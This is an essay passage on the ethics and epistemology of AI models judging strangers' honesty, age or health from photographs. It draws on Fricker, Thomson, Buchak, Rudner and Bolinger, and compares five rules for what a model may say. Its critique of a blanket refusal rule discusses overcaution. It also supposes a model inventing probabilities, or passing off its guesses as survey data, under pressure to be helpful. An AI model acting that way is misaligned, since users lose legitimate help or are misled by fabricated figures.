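When the officer told Dillon that he did not believe him, he gave a program's output more weight than Dillon's own word. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a listener's prejudice leads him to give a speaker too little credibility. A central example is the trial of Tom Robinson in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury does not believe a black man's truthful testimony.

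Dillon's case fits this definition only if the officer was prejudiced against him. If the officer would have believed the program over anyone, the cause was excessive trust in a machine. Fricker does not count innocent misjudgments of credibility as testimonial injustice. But another philosopher, José Medina, argues that credibility is comparative, so giving one source too much can mean giving another too little. On that view, too much trust in the program could wrong Dillon even if the officer was not prejudiced against him.

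A judgment that someone looks dishonest is closer to Fricker's main case, because it attacks the person's credibility directly. Suppose the applicant learns what the assistant said and tells the landlord that she is honest. By Bayes' rule, her denial should change the landlord's odds that she is dishonest as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(denial if dishonest) / P(denial if honest).

An honest applicant would deny the charge, and so would almost any dishonest one, so a denial leaves the odds about where the assistant's reply put them. Dillon's denial included details that an honest officer could check, but the applicant can say nothing that a liar would not also say. If the landlord gives the assistant's groundless judgment any weight, the applicant cannot undo that by denying it.

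The injustice is different when a claim concerns something only the person can report. If an assistant says that a man looks gay and he says that he is not, his answer is normally the best evidence. Someone who sides with the assistant trusts a guess from a picture over the answer a researcher would use to check that guess. The man may have reasons to hide the truth, but this does not make the picture more informative.

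Most people an assistant describes never get the chance to dispute the description. Fricker describes a pre-emptive form of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice keeps a listener from asking for someone's word. A landlord may wrong an applicant in this way if he consults a photograph when he could have asked her about her last tenancy. Even if he is just in a hurry, she still loses the chance to speak for herself.

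It is less clear how often people believe a machine over the person it describes. The writers in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment could not respond to an accusation, so the experiment did not test whether a denial would have changed the judges' minds. The arrests show that police sometimes disregard a truthful denial after a face match, but not how often they accept one.

### One model's error, repeated

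An AI model that misjudges strangers from their faces no more often than people such as landlords do can still do more harm if its errors all fall on the same people.

Suppose an applicant who would pay her rent applies to ten landlords, and each wrongly rejects 20% of such applicants. If their errors are independent, she can expect two rejections, and the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Suppose instead that all ten follow one model, which always gives the same answer about the same photograph and is wrong for 20% of good applicants. Good applicants still get two wrong rejections on average, but 20% of them get ten and the rest get none. An applicant needs only one flat, so she loses some time if two landlords reject her but has no home if all ten do.

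The variance of the number of wrong rejections shows what happens between these extremes. With n landlords, an error rate e and a correlation ρ between any two landlords' errors, it is

n e(1 − e)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If ten landlords each misjudge 20% of people, the number of errors per person has a variance of 1.6 when the landlords' errors are independent and 16 when they coincide completely. The larger variance means that the same total number of errors falls on fewer people.

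Real landlords' judgments are not completely independent, because people partly share their impressions of faces. In Rule and colleagues' experiment, two students' ratings of trustworthiness correlated .20 on average. If landlords' errors had the same correlation, the variance would be about 4.5. A model's answers can also vary, because it chooses words partly at random and landlords may phrase the question differently or upload different pictures. The concentration of errors therefore depends on how consistent a model is and how many landlords rely on it. Using several companies' models might not help much, since Lehr and colleagues found similar patterns of face-based judgment in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

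Repetition also makes an error look better supported. Two landlords who ask the same assistant about an applicant and then compare notes may think they have two independent opinions, when both came from the assistant. The police in Jacksonville Beach were in a similar position when the manager picked out the man the program had already picked.

A shared model is easier to correct than ten thousand landlords. If its developer discovers that it misjudges people with low brows or worn clothes, a single correction can help everyone it describes. But the developer first has to discover the error, and the people who could report it, the rejected applicants, do not know that a model judged them.

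## How much evidence a claim about a person needs

People can rarely correct an AI model that misjudges them, so it is important that the model has enough evidence before it makes a claim about them. Philosophers have studied how much evidence is enough, mostly with examples from courtrooms and lotteries. They disagree about whether a very high probability can justify a flat claim about one person. A face doesn't make it highly probable that someone is honest or dishonest, so under most of their theories, the landlord's assistant can't justify a flat claim about someone's honesty from a photograph alone.

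### What a speaker needs in order to assert something

When someone makes a claim without hedging, a listener can fairly ask "How do you know?", even if the speaker never claimed to know. A speaker who answers "I think so" or "probably" has replaced the claim with a weaker one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes how philosophers have used such exchanges to argue that assertion requires knowledge. Timothy Williamson gave the best-known version of this rule: "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p."

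The argument has three premises when applied to the tenant. An assistant that writes "she is dishonest" asserts that she is. Speakers may assert only what they know. Nobody can know from a photograph of a woman's face that she is dishonest, because impressions of trustworthiness are barely more accurate than chance. The assistant therefore should not write the sentence, even if she is dishonest, because a lucky guess is not knowledge.

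In *Norms of Assertion*, Lackey (2007) rejects the second premise. One of her counterexamples is a teacher who does not believe in evolution for religious reasons, but recognises that the evidence supports it and teaches it to her pupils. She does not know what she asserts, because knowledge requires belief, yet she does nothing wrong. Lackey proposes that speakers may assert something only if it is reasonable for them to believe it and they assert it at least partly for that reason. This norm suits AI models better than Williamson's, because it does not require belief, and it is unclear whether language models have beliefs. But it still does not permit the assistant to call the tenant dishonest, because a face is not a good enough reason to believe that someone is dishonest.

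Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, set a lower standard. They think people should say what they believe, and that belief requires only fairly modest confidence. People do say "it will rain tomorrow" after a forecast that leaves real doubt. On this view, if 95% of tenants pay their rent, the assistant could say that the applicant will pay hers, though her photograph would add nothing to the evidence. The assistant still should not say "she is dishonest" unless it has grounds to think that likely.

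| What the assistant says | Its evidence | Knowledge norm | Reasonable-belief norm | Weak norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wears glasses | They are visible | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| She is over 25 | She looks about 35 | Perhaps | Allowed | Allowed |
| She will pay her rent | 95% of tenants do | Not allowed | Disputed | Allowed |
| She is dishonest | Her face | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

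An assistant might try to satisfy these norms by asserting a probability instead. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that people can know probabilities as well as facts, so a 60% credence that a friend is in Amsterdam can be knowledge. If Moss is right, the knowledge norm also applies to "she will probably stop paying", so the assistant may write this only if it knows the probability.

Moss thinks it is difficult to know a probability about one person. Suppose six in ten spectators at a rodeo climbed in over the fence without a ticket. It is reasonable to be 60% confident that Elwood, one of the spectators, did. But on Moss's account we do not know that he is 60% likely to have done so, because we cannot rule out that he is an exception to the statistics about the crowd. Likewise, the assistant could know that 13% of applicants with a certain label stop paying without knowing that this applicant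 has a 13% chance of doing so.

Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, objects that Moss's account of legal proof depends on a moral rule, roughly that we should keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a generalisation, and argues that we should reject the account. If we do, a good statistic about similar applicants might be enough for a claim about this applicant's chances. But the assistant would still need that statistic, and nobody has one that links faces to honesty.

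### Whether a language model asserts anything

These norms apply to assertions, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can make one. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements in *AI Assertion*. A speaker's outputs must have the function of describing something, and others must be able to sanction the speaker, because assertion is a social practice in which people hold each other to norms. A model that has learned only to continue text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think the model still fails the second.

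Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds weighty considerations on both sides of whether chatbots make assertions, and calls them "proto-assertors", which do something close to asserting. Marsili thinks there are several conceptions of assertion, and that machines satisfy some better than others. This would explain why people feel both that chatbots assert things and that they do not.

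The landlord may rely on the assistant's reply whether or not it counts as an assertion. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, holds that saying "I know" is subject to strict moral constraints because it invites the hearer to take the speaker's word and act on it. A fuel gauge makes no assertions, but a manufacturer should not sell one that points to "full" at random, because drivers rely on it. A developer who trains an assistant to answer questions about strangers has a similar responsibility, even if the assistant's sentences are not assertions.

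Butlin and Viebahn also point out that people can use AI systems to generate assertions on their own behalf. If the landlord forwards the assistant's reply to a colleague as his own assessment of the applicant, he has made the claim himself and needs as much evidence for it as if he had written it.

### Evidence about a crowd and evidence about one person

Suppose 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium but only ten of them bought tickets. The organisers sue one spectator, John, for getting in without paying. There is a 99% chance that he did. Most people still think a court should not find against John on this evidence alone. They would, however, accept a video of him climbing over a fence, even if the video were no more likely to be right.

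Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the difference by asking what the court would have believed if John had bought a ticket. The video would most probably not have shown him on the fence, so the court would not have found against him. But the attendance figures would have been almost the same, and a court that relied on them would still have found against him. Philosophers call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false, which is unrelated to the sensitivity of a medical test or a classifier. A finding based on the video is sensitive in this sense, unlike one based on the attendance figures.

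The same difference appears outside the law. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery does not know that it has lost, even after the draw, until they check the result. Reading the numbers in a newspaper gives them that knowledge, even if a misprint is likely enough to make the risk of error just as high. So before checking, they lacked something other than a higher probability of being right.

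Thomson looks for the difference in causes. In her main example, a cab forces a woman off the road at night. Six of every ten cabs in town that night belong to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab, but this fact has no causal connection with the accident. If a witness thought the cab looked red, the fact that it was red would explain what the witness saw. If a red cab crashed four blocks further on and its driver seemed drunk, his drunkenness would explain both accidents. Thomson thinks people who ask for "individualised" evidence want evidence with this kind of causal connection.

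In Thomson's view, individualised evidence provides something like a guarantee, so that if the claim is true, the speaker was not just lucky. It need not make the claim more probable, since a witness at night may be less reliable than a good statistic. Thomson imagines Alfred telling Bert, who holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, to throw them away because "I know you are going to lose". If Bert does so and then learns that Alfred had only counted the tickets, he has as much right to complain if his tickets lose as if one of them wins. A landlord could complain in the same way if he learned that an assistant had called his applicant dishonest because of her mouth, even if she later proved to be dishonest.

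Under the causal test, some of what a landlord might consult is individualised evidence and some is not. An applicant's payment record is individualised evidence, even though it consists of numbers, because her income and habits produced it and will also affect her future payments. Thomson accepts that statistics can be individualised evidence. Figures on the race of an employer's staff, for example, may point to an intention to discriminate that would also explain why the employer turned down a particular applicant.

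A worn coat would be very weak evidence that the applicant will miss the rent, though it might pass the causal test. Being short of money could cause someone both to keep an old coat and to miss the rent, but many people with old coats pay on time, and some rich people like old coats. Nobody has established any causal connection between the shape of the applicant's jaw or mouth and honesty.

A program's specificity can make its labels look more sensitive to the truth about a person than they are. Suppose a program that labels people as unlikely to pay their rent leaves 73% of the tenants who do pay unlabelled. That figure comes from other people with other faces, so it doesn't show that the program would probably have left this applicant unlabelled if she were going to pay. If the program responds to the shape of her jaw, it would have labelled her anyway, because her jaw would have been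 the same.

### Belief, credence and blame

Buchak argues in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* that evidence can justify high confidence in a claim without justifying belief in it. In one example, someone steals your phone from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present, and you know that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. The odds are then 10 to 1 that Jake took it, or about 91%. Buchak thinks you should be that confident, and should bet on Jake if you have to bet, but should not believe that he did it. If men and women were equally likely to steal and a witness who is 90% reliable said she saw Jake take the phone, you could believe he did it, even though your confidence would be slightly lower, at 90%.

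Buchak adds that a guilty look could also justify the belief if such looks were a strong though imperfect sign of guilt. Jake's guilt would cause the look, but it could not cause him to be a man. Her example therefore allows that we can learn something about a person from a face, but only from one reacting to a particular event. A real photograph rarely meets her condition that the look be a strong sign. The portraits of students who later cheated on a test could not have shown guilt about it, because the researchers took them before the test. Likewise, a landlord who wants to know what an applicant will do next year cannot see her reaction to it in a portrait taken now.

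If you then learn both that Jake's guilty look came from cold medicine and that men are even more likely to steal than you thought, Buchak thinks you could become more confident that he stole the phone but have to give up your belief that he did. If that's right, no level of confidence is enough on its own for belief.

Buchak argues that blaming people and holding them responsible depends on what we believe about them, and that a high credence cannot replace such a belief. *Statistical resentment* argues similarly that knowing 95% of your co-workers speak badly of each other behind their backs does not make it appropriate to resent a particular colleague for it. It could be appropriate if a reliable friend told you what that colleague said. Saying "She is dishonest" is close to blaming her, so the landlord would need evidence of something she did.

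### Objections to requiring individual evidence

Some philosophers think a sufficiently high probability should be enough. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence can suffice even for a criminal conviction. Enoch and colleagues take this view seriously, although they defend the distinction between the two kinds of evidence. They ask readers to choose, for their children, between a legal system that convicts only on knowledge or sensitive evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism, because it puts a philosophical ideal above protecting the innocent.

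One argument against relying on statistics in court is about incentives. If a court will find John liable for entering an event without a ticket because most of the crowd had none, buying a ticket does not protect him, so the court gives him no reason to buy one. The argument also applies well to tenants. A landlord who judges applicants by their faces gives them no reason to pay rent on time, since a good record will not change how they look.

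Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, points to the people who lose when courts refuse to use statistics. Several companies may have sold the same harmful drug, and a patient may have no way to show which company's pills she took. If the court insists on individual evidence, she gets nothing. This is a strong reason to accept statistics in some lawsuits, but a landlord choosing a tenant is in a different position from the patient, because the applicant has not harmed him and he can ask for references.

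Critics also question whether anyone has found the right distinction. Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, offers counterexamples to both the causal and sensitivity accounts. He adds that both implausibly imply that a court is always at fault when it convicts an innocent person. Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge that they find in Thomson's argument, but they do not claim that sensitivity settles the question.

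A more general objection is that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since we trust a witness because witnesses like her are usually right. Thomson replies that this is no problem for people who want individualised evidence. We can use statistics about eyesight to judge how confident to be that the cab's colour caused the witness to see red, but we are still relying on a causal connection with this particular cab.

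The dispute is about cases like John's, where the probability is very high. An assistant that judges honesty from a portrait has neither the causal connection Thomson wants nor the 99% probability her critics would accept. So even a landlord who agreed with Krauss could not defend the assistant's claim.

### The cost of a mistake

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence a claim needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

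A simple rule makes this argument precise. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, B the benefit of making it if it is true, and H the harm of making it if it is false. If saying nothing has a value of zero, the expected value of speaking is

pB − (1 − p)H,

which is positive only if

p > H/(H + B).

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the speaker needs to be more than 50% sure the claim is true before making it. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

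Suppose that causing a good applicant to lose a flat does nine times as much harm as sparing a landlord a bad tenant does good. If the assistant told landlords "she will stop paying" about 100 applicants who each had a 13% chance of doing so, it would be right about 13 of them and wrong about 87. Counting each bad tenant avoided as one unit of benefit, the benefits would total 13 and the harms 783 (87 × 9), a net loss of 770. For a 13% probability to justify the claim, the benefit of a correct claim would have to be almost seven times the harm of a wrong one.

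The threshold depends heavily on whose losses count. A landlord with many applicants loses little by turning away a good one. If only his losses counted, H and the threshold would both be close to zero, and a slight suspicion would justify rejecting someone. The applicant bears most of the harm of a false accusation, so the threshold reaches 90% only if her losses count too.

Passing the threshold may not be sufficient either. The 99% chance that John did not pay is well above 90%, so someone who treated the rule as complete would accuse him. Those who want individual evidence can still accept the rule as a minimum. Thomson herself thinks that it matters how bad a mistake would be. If someone asks whether there is cold chicken in the refrigerator, remembering that you put some there this morning is normally enough. But if your being wrong would cause them a terrible loss, you ought to get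 up and look. She thinks, however, that higher stakes call for more certainty that one has a guarantee, and a larger lottery raises the probability without providing a guarantee.

The rule also requires a reliable probability, p. No one has measured how often assistants are right when they judge honesty from portraits, so their stated confidence cannot be used as p.

The assistant would not avoid the problem by reporting only the probability and leaving the decision to the landlord. Rudner considered the same suggestion for scientists and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so must decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Other philosophers answer that a person can have a degree of belief without accepting any hypothesis about it. That may be true of a private state of mind, but a landlord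 can act on a number as soon as the assistant writes it. If the assistant reports a 40% risk when the true rate is 5%, the landlord may reject the applicant, just as they might after an outright accusation.

### Moral reasons and belief

Rudner's argument is about accepting a hypothesis. Some philosophers now defend a stronger view, called moral encroachment, that whether a belief is justified depends partly on how morally bad a mistake would be. On this view, two people with the same evidence could differ in what they may believe if one belief would wrong somebody and the other would not.

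Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, gives the example of someone who concludes that Jones is a janitor because most Salvadoreans at his school are janitors. She argues that accepting a claim means no longer taking seriously the possibility that it is false, and that a person may do this only if the evidence is strong enough given the harm a mistake would do. Inferences from race repeatedly expose members of the same group to such mistakes. She therefore concludes that accepting the claim about Jones is an epistemic error as well as a moral one, even though the claim is probably true.

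The argument applies to a model that many landlords use. If it infers unreliability from looks that are common in one ethnic group, its mistakes will harm the same people each time. On Bolinger's view, the landlords would need better evidence before accepting its judgments than if the mistakes fell on people at random. They would also need better evidence to believe that an applicant is dishonest than that she is honest, if only the first belief puts her at risk.

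A related view is that a belief can itself wrong someone, whatever the believer does afterwards. Philosophers call this doxastic wronging. Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, describe a recovering alcoholic who has stayed sober through a party where a colleague spilled wine on his sleeve. At home his partner smells the wine and believes that he has been drinking. He feels wronged by her belief, before she has said or done anything. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, separates this idea from moral encroachment, the view that the moral stakes of a belief raise the standard of evidence for it. One could accept either view without the other, though Basu prefers to combine them.

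*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* argues that beliefs only seem to wrong people, and that related ideas can explain why they seem to. For example, the partner might owe an apology for a careless way of thinking, or for how she looked at him. Defenders of the view that beliefs can wrong people reply that beliefs differ from credences because forming a belief closes an inquiry. A landlord who has concluded that an applicant is dishonest will not call her last landlord, but one who is unsure might. Critics can answer that if the wrong is his failure to call, it is something he did rather than something he believed.

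Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, defends the traditional view that only evidence and truth bear on whether a belief is justified. Her example is someone who believes that a woman at a firm is probably an administrative assistant because most women there are. She thinks that such a belief can have morally important features, but that we can recognise these without changing the standard of evidence. *Morality Does Not Encroach* adds that moral and epistemic demands cannot always agree. If they sometimes conflict anyway, wanting to reconcile them is a weaker reason to accept moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations also bear on whether a belief is justified.

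Gardiner's view that only evidence determines whether a claim is justified has a practical advantage. People can agree on how well the facts support a claim before they argue about its consequences. A developer could then record how accurate an assistant's judgments are and decide separately which ones it should voice. The two camps would still disagree about a label that was right 95% of the time but applied mostly to one ethnic group. They have no reason to disagree about judging honesty from faces, because the evidence is inadequate even by Gardiner's standard.

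The debate over doxastic wronging also matters less for the assistant than for the landlord. If language models have no beliefs, they cannot wrong anyone by believing something. But the landlord forms a belief when he reads the reply, and if beliefs can wrong people, the assistant has led him to wrong the applicant.

### Whether "she may be dishonest" is safer

An assistant could weaken "she is dishonest" to "she may be dishonest". Van Elswyk explains in *Hedging in discourse* that speakers who make a plain statement signal by default that they know it to be true. A hedge such as "probably" or "I think" replaces this signal with a weaker one. In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk adds that a hedge changes what the listener has good reason to conclude and reduces the speaker's responsibility without removing it.

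Taken literally, "she may be dishonest" means roughly that nothing the speaker knows rules out her dishonesty, which is true of nearly every stranger. An assistant can therefore usually say it without violating the knowledge norm, since it knows that it can't rule out her dishonesty. But because the sentence would be pointless if it meant only that, a landlord who reads it about one applicant will assume that the assistant had some reason to mention dishonesty in her case.

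The landlord's inference can be quite reasonable and still mislead him. Suppose he thinks that 10% of applicants are dishonest. He expects the assistant to raise the possibility for 40% of dishonest applicants but only 10% of honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is dishonest after such a remark is

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 31%.

If the assistant actually makes the remark about 10% of applicants, whether or not they are honest, the chance is still 10%, and the assistant has tripled the landlord's suspicion for no good reason, even though the remark was literally true.

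A hedge can also change what the applicant has to prove. *Possibility Shifting, Error Slicing, and Rendering Relevant* (Gardiner, 2021) discusses the view that evidence establishes a claim only if it addresses the relevant ways the claim could be false. If raising a possibility makes it relevant, then once the assistant mentions that the applicant might be dishonest, references that would have satisfied the landlord may no longer be enough.

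The threshold rule gives no general licence to hedge either. If "may be" makes the landlord half as likely to act on the claim, it halves both the harm of a false claim and the benefit of a true one, and

(H/2) / (H/2 + B/2) = H/(H + B).

Hedging a claim about a person lowers the evidence it needs only if the hedge reduces the harm more than the benefit, for example because a landlord responds by calling the applicant's last landlord. If he quietly picks another applicant instead, she is no better off than if the assistant had accused her outright.

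Thomson notes that moral constraints apply to weaker sentences as well as to "I know". A hedge is honest if the speaker has a reason that applies to this person more than to others, and if the wording does not make that reason sound stronger than it is. "She may be a nurse, because her tunic looks like a uniform" meets both conditions, and it lets the landlord judge the reason for himself. "She may be dishonest" fails the first condition if the assistant had equally good grounds to say it about any other applicant.

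Saying "I can't tell from a photograph whether she is honest" avoids this problem because the statement describes the evidence and is equally true of everyone. It can still mislead if the assistant uses it selectively. If the assistant praises most applicants' characters but says it can't judge hers, the landlord may conclude that it saw something wrong with her.

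## Rules a model could follow, tested on hard cases

A developer cannot decide in advance what a model should say about every photograph people upload, so the model needs a general rule. The table lists five candidate rules and how a model following each would reply to the landlord who asks whether an applicant looks trustworthy.

| Name | Rule | Reply to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline every request for an appearance judgment and offer nothing in its place | "I can't make judgments about people from photographs." |
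| Description | State only what anyone could confirm by looking at the picture | "She has short hair and glasses, wears a blue coat and is not smiling." |
| Impression | Report how viewers would probably react, and claim nothing about the person | "Many viewers would read this expression as stern." |
| Probability | Give a probability with its base rate and the source of both, or say that none exists | "I know of no tested figure that links a face to honesty." |
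| Stakes | Make a claim only if the evidence is strong enough for the harm an error would do | "A mistake could cost her a home, and a face is too little to go on. Ask her last landlord." |

A model that follows the refusal rule never accuses anybody, and a developer can easily test whether it follows the rule. But the reply gives no reason, so the landlord may suspect that the assistant is hiding something. Adding "because a face doesn't show that" would help. A bigger problem is that the rule also blocks good inferences. If the applicant's tunic has a hospital's name on it, the assistant isn't allowed to say that she probably works there, even though the landlord could check with one phone call.

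Under the description rule, the landlord can compare every sentence with the photograph, but choosing what to mention is difficult. If the landlord asks about trustworthiness and the assistant mentions a frayed collar, the assistant seems to be answering the question. A developer could reduce this problem by having the model describe the same features of everyone, whatever the user asks. The developer would still have to decide what counts as visible, since glasses do but "she looks tired" is an interpretation.

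The impression rule at least concerns something researchers can measure, since a crowd's average reaction to a face is stable. But the landlord wants to know about the applicant, and he may hear the reply as a verdict on her. Suppose viewers find her less trustworthy-looking than 84% of people, which is one standard deviation below average. If looks and trustworthiness correlate at .14, as in Foo and colleagues' meta-analysis, and both follow a bell curve, our best estimate of her actual trustworthiness is only 0.14 standard deviations below average. That estimate would put her above about 44% of people, while a landlord who takes the impression literally would put her above only 16%. If the true correlation is zero, as the experiments in Zurich suggest, our best estimate is that she is average.

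Models may also be wrong about what viewers think, as they often were in Kang and colleagues' test with videos. An assistant that says "many viewers" without data about them may be presenting its own guess as a survey result.

The probability rule lets a listener see which group a number comes from. It leaves a model with almost nothing to tell the landlord, because nobody has tested such judgments against how tenants behave. Saying so little reflects the evidence fairly, but a model under pressure to be helpful might invent a number, which would look more scientific than a vague remark.

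Under the stakes rule, the assistant voices a judgment only if the probability that it is true exceeds H/(H + B), where H is the harm of a false claim and B is the benefit of a true one. This explains why weak evidence can justify a warning but not an accusation. However, the assistant has to guess what the user will do with the answer, and a landlord can leave out that he is a landlord. The assistant also might not be allowed to ask him. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company's models should behave, told models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse a possibly illicit request (OpenAI, 2025).

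### Six hard cases

The rules differ more when the person asking has a good reason to ask. The refusal rule would have the assistant decline every appearance judgment in the cases below, and the probability rule would let it offer a tested figure only for age. The table shows the results of the other three rules.

| Case | Description | Impression | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blind woman asks about a man at her table | "He has a grey beard. He is smiling and facing you." | "Most people would find him friendly." | The description, with a rough age |
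| A user asks about his own profile picture | "Your eyes are in shadow." | "Many viewers would find you reserved." | Both, since he bears the cost of an error |
| A shop assistant asks if a customer is old enough to buy wine | "She has long hair and smooth skin." | "Most people would take her for over 25." | "Ask for identification." |
| A user says her husband suddenly looks odd | "One corner of his mouth hangs lower." | "Many viewers would think he looks unwell." | "This can be a sign of a stroke. Call an ambulance." |
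| A woman asks if the man outside her door is dangerous | "He is holding a parcel." | "Many people would find him threatening." | "Keep the door locked. Call the police if he tries to get in." |
| An archivist wants a caption for an old photograph | "A woman holds a baby. Two children lean on her." | "Many viewers see worry in her face." | A caption that follows the archive's records |

### Describing people to a blind user

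Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted helpers, gave some of its users an early version of GPT-4 that could interpret images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), these users wanted to know how they looked in pictures, and what other people looked like, both in person and in social media posts. If an assistant refuses to describe faces, sighted users lose little because they can look for themselves, but a blind user may have no other way to find out.

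The description rule suits this case best, though it is harder to apply than it seems. If the assistant wrongly says that the applicant is wearing glasses, the landlord can see the error in the photograph, but a blind user cannot check even a claim like that within the conversation. In Asadi and colleagues' experiments, leading models confidently described pictures that nobody had given them, so an assistant should tell her when a picture is dark or blurred. Developers can calibrate its confidence about visible features, unlike its confidence about character, by testing it on pictures whose contents they know.

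She may also want more than a list of features. At a dinner, sighted guests guess people's ages and notice who seems amused. Telling her "He is smiling and leaning towards you" gives her much of the information they have without judging what he feels. The model could also tell her how his smile is likely to come across to the other guests, since they will react to it and she may want to know how. It should make clear that it is describing their likely impressions rather than his feelings.

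Gender and ethnicity are more delicate. In *"It's Complicated"*, Bennett and colleagues (2021) interviewed people of colour and non-binary or transgender people who use screen readers, which read text aloud. They could consider the problem both as readers of image descriptions and as people whom a description might misrepresent. An assistant can mention a beard, a dress or dark skin without naming an identity, and it can use the words in a person's own profile if there is one. Leaving out these details would avoid mistakes, but the blind user would then know less than sighted people do.

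### Feedback on one's own profile picture

Someone who asks how he comes across in a picture wants to know what viewers would think of him, so a model that follows the impression rule answers his question. He is also the person being described, and he can ignore the answer or upload another picture. The answer may be useful, because looking suited to a job helped applicants on Freelancer.com, and people can judge the same person differently in different photographs.

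The assistant should not promise too much, though, because viewers agree only weakly about which faces look trustworthy. In Rule and colleagues' experiment, one student's ratings would correlate about .45 with the average of a large crowd. By the arcsine formula, an assistant that knew the crowd's ranking perfectly would predict which of two faces a single viewer finds more trustworthy about 65% of the time. Its advice is therefore more useful to someone choosing a picture for thousands of website visitors than to someone who wants to impress one particular date. The 65% estimate comes from comparing different people, so it may not hold for two pictures of the same person.

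The assistant would do better to say "Many viewers would find you reserved, perhaps because your eyes are in shadow," which points to something he can change, than "You look unfriendly," which sounds like a remark about him. It should also stick to lighting, clothes and expression unless he asks for more. Telling him that people tend to distrust faces like his may be right about viewers, but he can do nothing about that judgment.

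### Checking someone's age

Age is the only case where good data support the probability rule. In NIST's 2014 study of age-estimation software, the best program came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. NIST later began an ongoing evaluation. Biometric Update's *ROC is the top US firm for age estimation* reported that by late 2024 the second-best program had an average error of 2.96 years across three collections of photographs.

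An average error of three years is too large for deciding whether someone is 18. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is

σ = average error × √(π/2) ≈ 3 × 1.253 ≈ 3.8 years.

The bell curve is a reasonable approximation. For the 2014 program, whose average error was 4.3 years, it predicts that 65% of estimates fall within five years, close to NIST's measured 67%. The table shows how often a program with an average error of three years would put people above each limit.

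| True age | Estimated at 18 or over | Estimated at 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 9% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 91% |

Many shops ask customers who look under 25 for identification even when the legal age is 18. NIST tests software on the same policy, which it calls Challenge 25. According to Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*, the test measures whether programs reliably flag people close to 17 for a further check. The false positive rate is the share of these people whom a program estimates to be 25 or older.

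The best programs have improved quickly. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS* reported that false positive rates on one set of photographs ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% when NIST first published such results in 2024. In May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That is close to the 2% in the table. The 2024 results also show that accuracy varies widely between age-estimation programs, so a figure should be given with the name of the program.

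Errors in the other direction affect adults. NIST's *cognitec 001*, its page on one company's program, defines the false negative rate as the share of people of a given age above the limit whom a program estimates to be below it. In the May results, a program from the company Entrust had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. These were the lowest and second-lowest rates so far, but the program misjudged men more than twice as often as women. The harm is small if a misjudged man only has to show his passport, and larger if a website locks him out.

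A general-purpose assistant should not apply these figures to itself. NIST tests specialised software, much of it on photographs of uniform quality from visa and immigration files. The three general-purpose models that Athar and colleagues tested on Indian identity photographs made larger errors. Assuming the same bell curve, such models would estimate that between 6% and 11% of 17-year-olds are 25 or over. An assistant can therefore estimate that a customer is about 25 and give its likely error, but it should add that only a document can confirm the customer's age. Under the refusal rule, it would withhold a useful estimate. Under the stakes rule, its advice to the shop assistant would be the same as Challenge 25, because asking for identification is so easy.

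### Signs of illness

The right reply to a photograph can depend on who asks. Suppose a woman uploads a picture of her husband, whose mouth has suddenly begun to droop on one side. Warning her of a possible stroke could save his life, while a false alarm would give them an anxious evening. If the benefit of a correct warning is fifty times the harm of a false alarm, the assistant should warn her when the chance of a stroke is above 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. If three of 100 such warnings were right, the benefit would be 150 units and the harm 97, counting each false alarm as one unit. The assistant should tell her to call an ambulance even though it cannot diagnose a stroke from a picture.

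Now suppose an employer uploads a photo of a job applicant and asks if he is ill. The evidence may be the same, but an answer would give the employer either private medical information or a false suspicion, and the applicant would gain nothing. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore close to 100%. Of the five rules, only the stakes rule separates these cases by itself.

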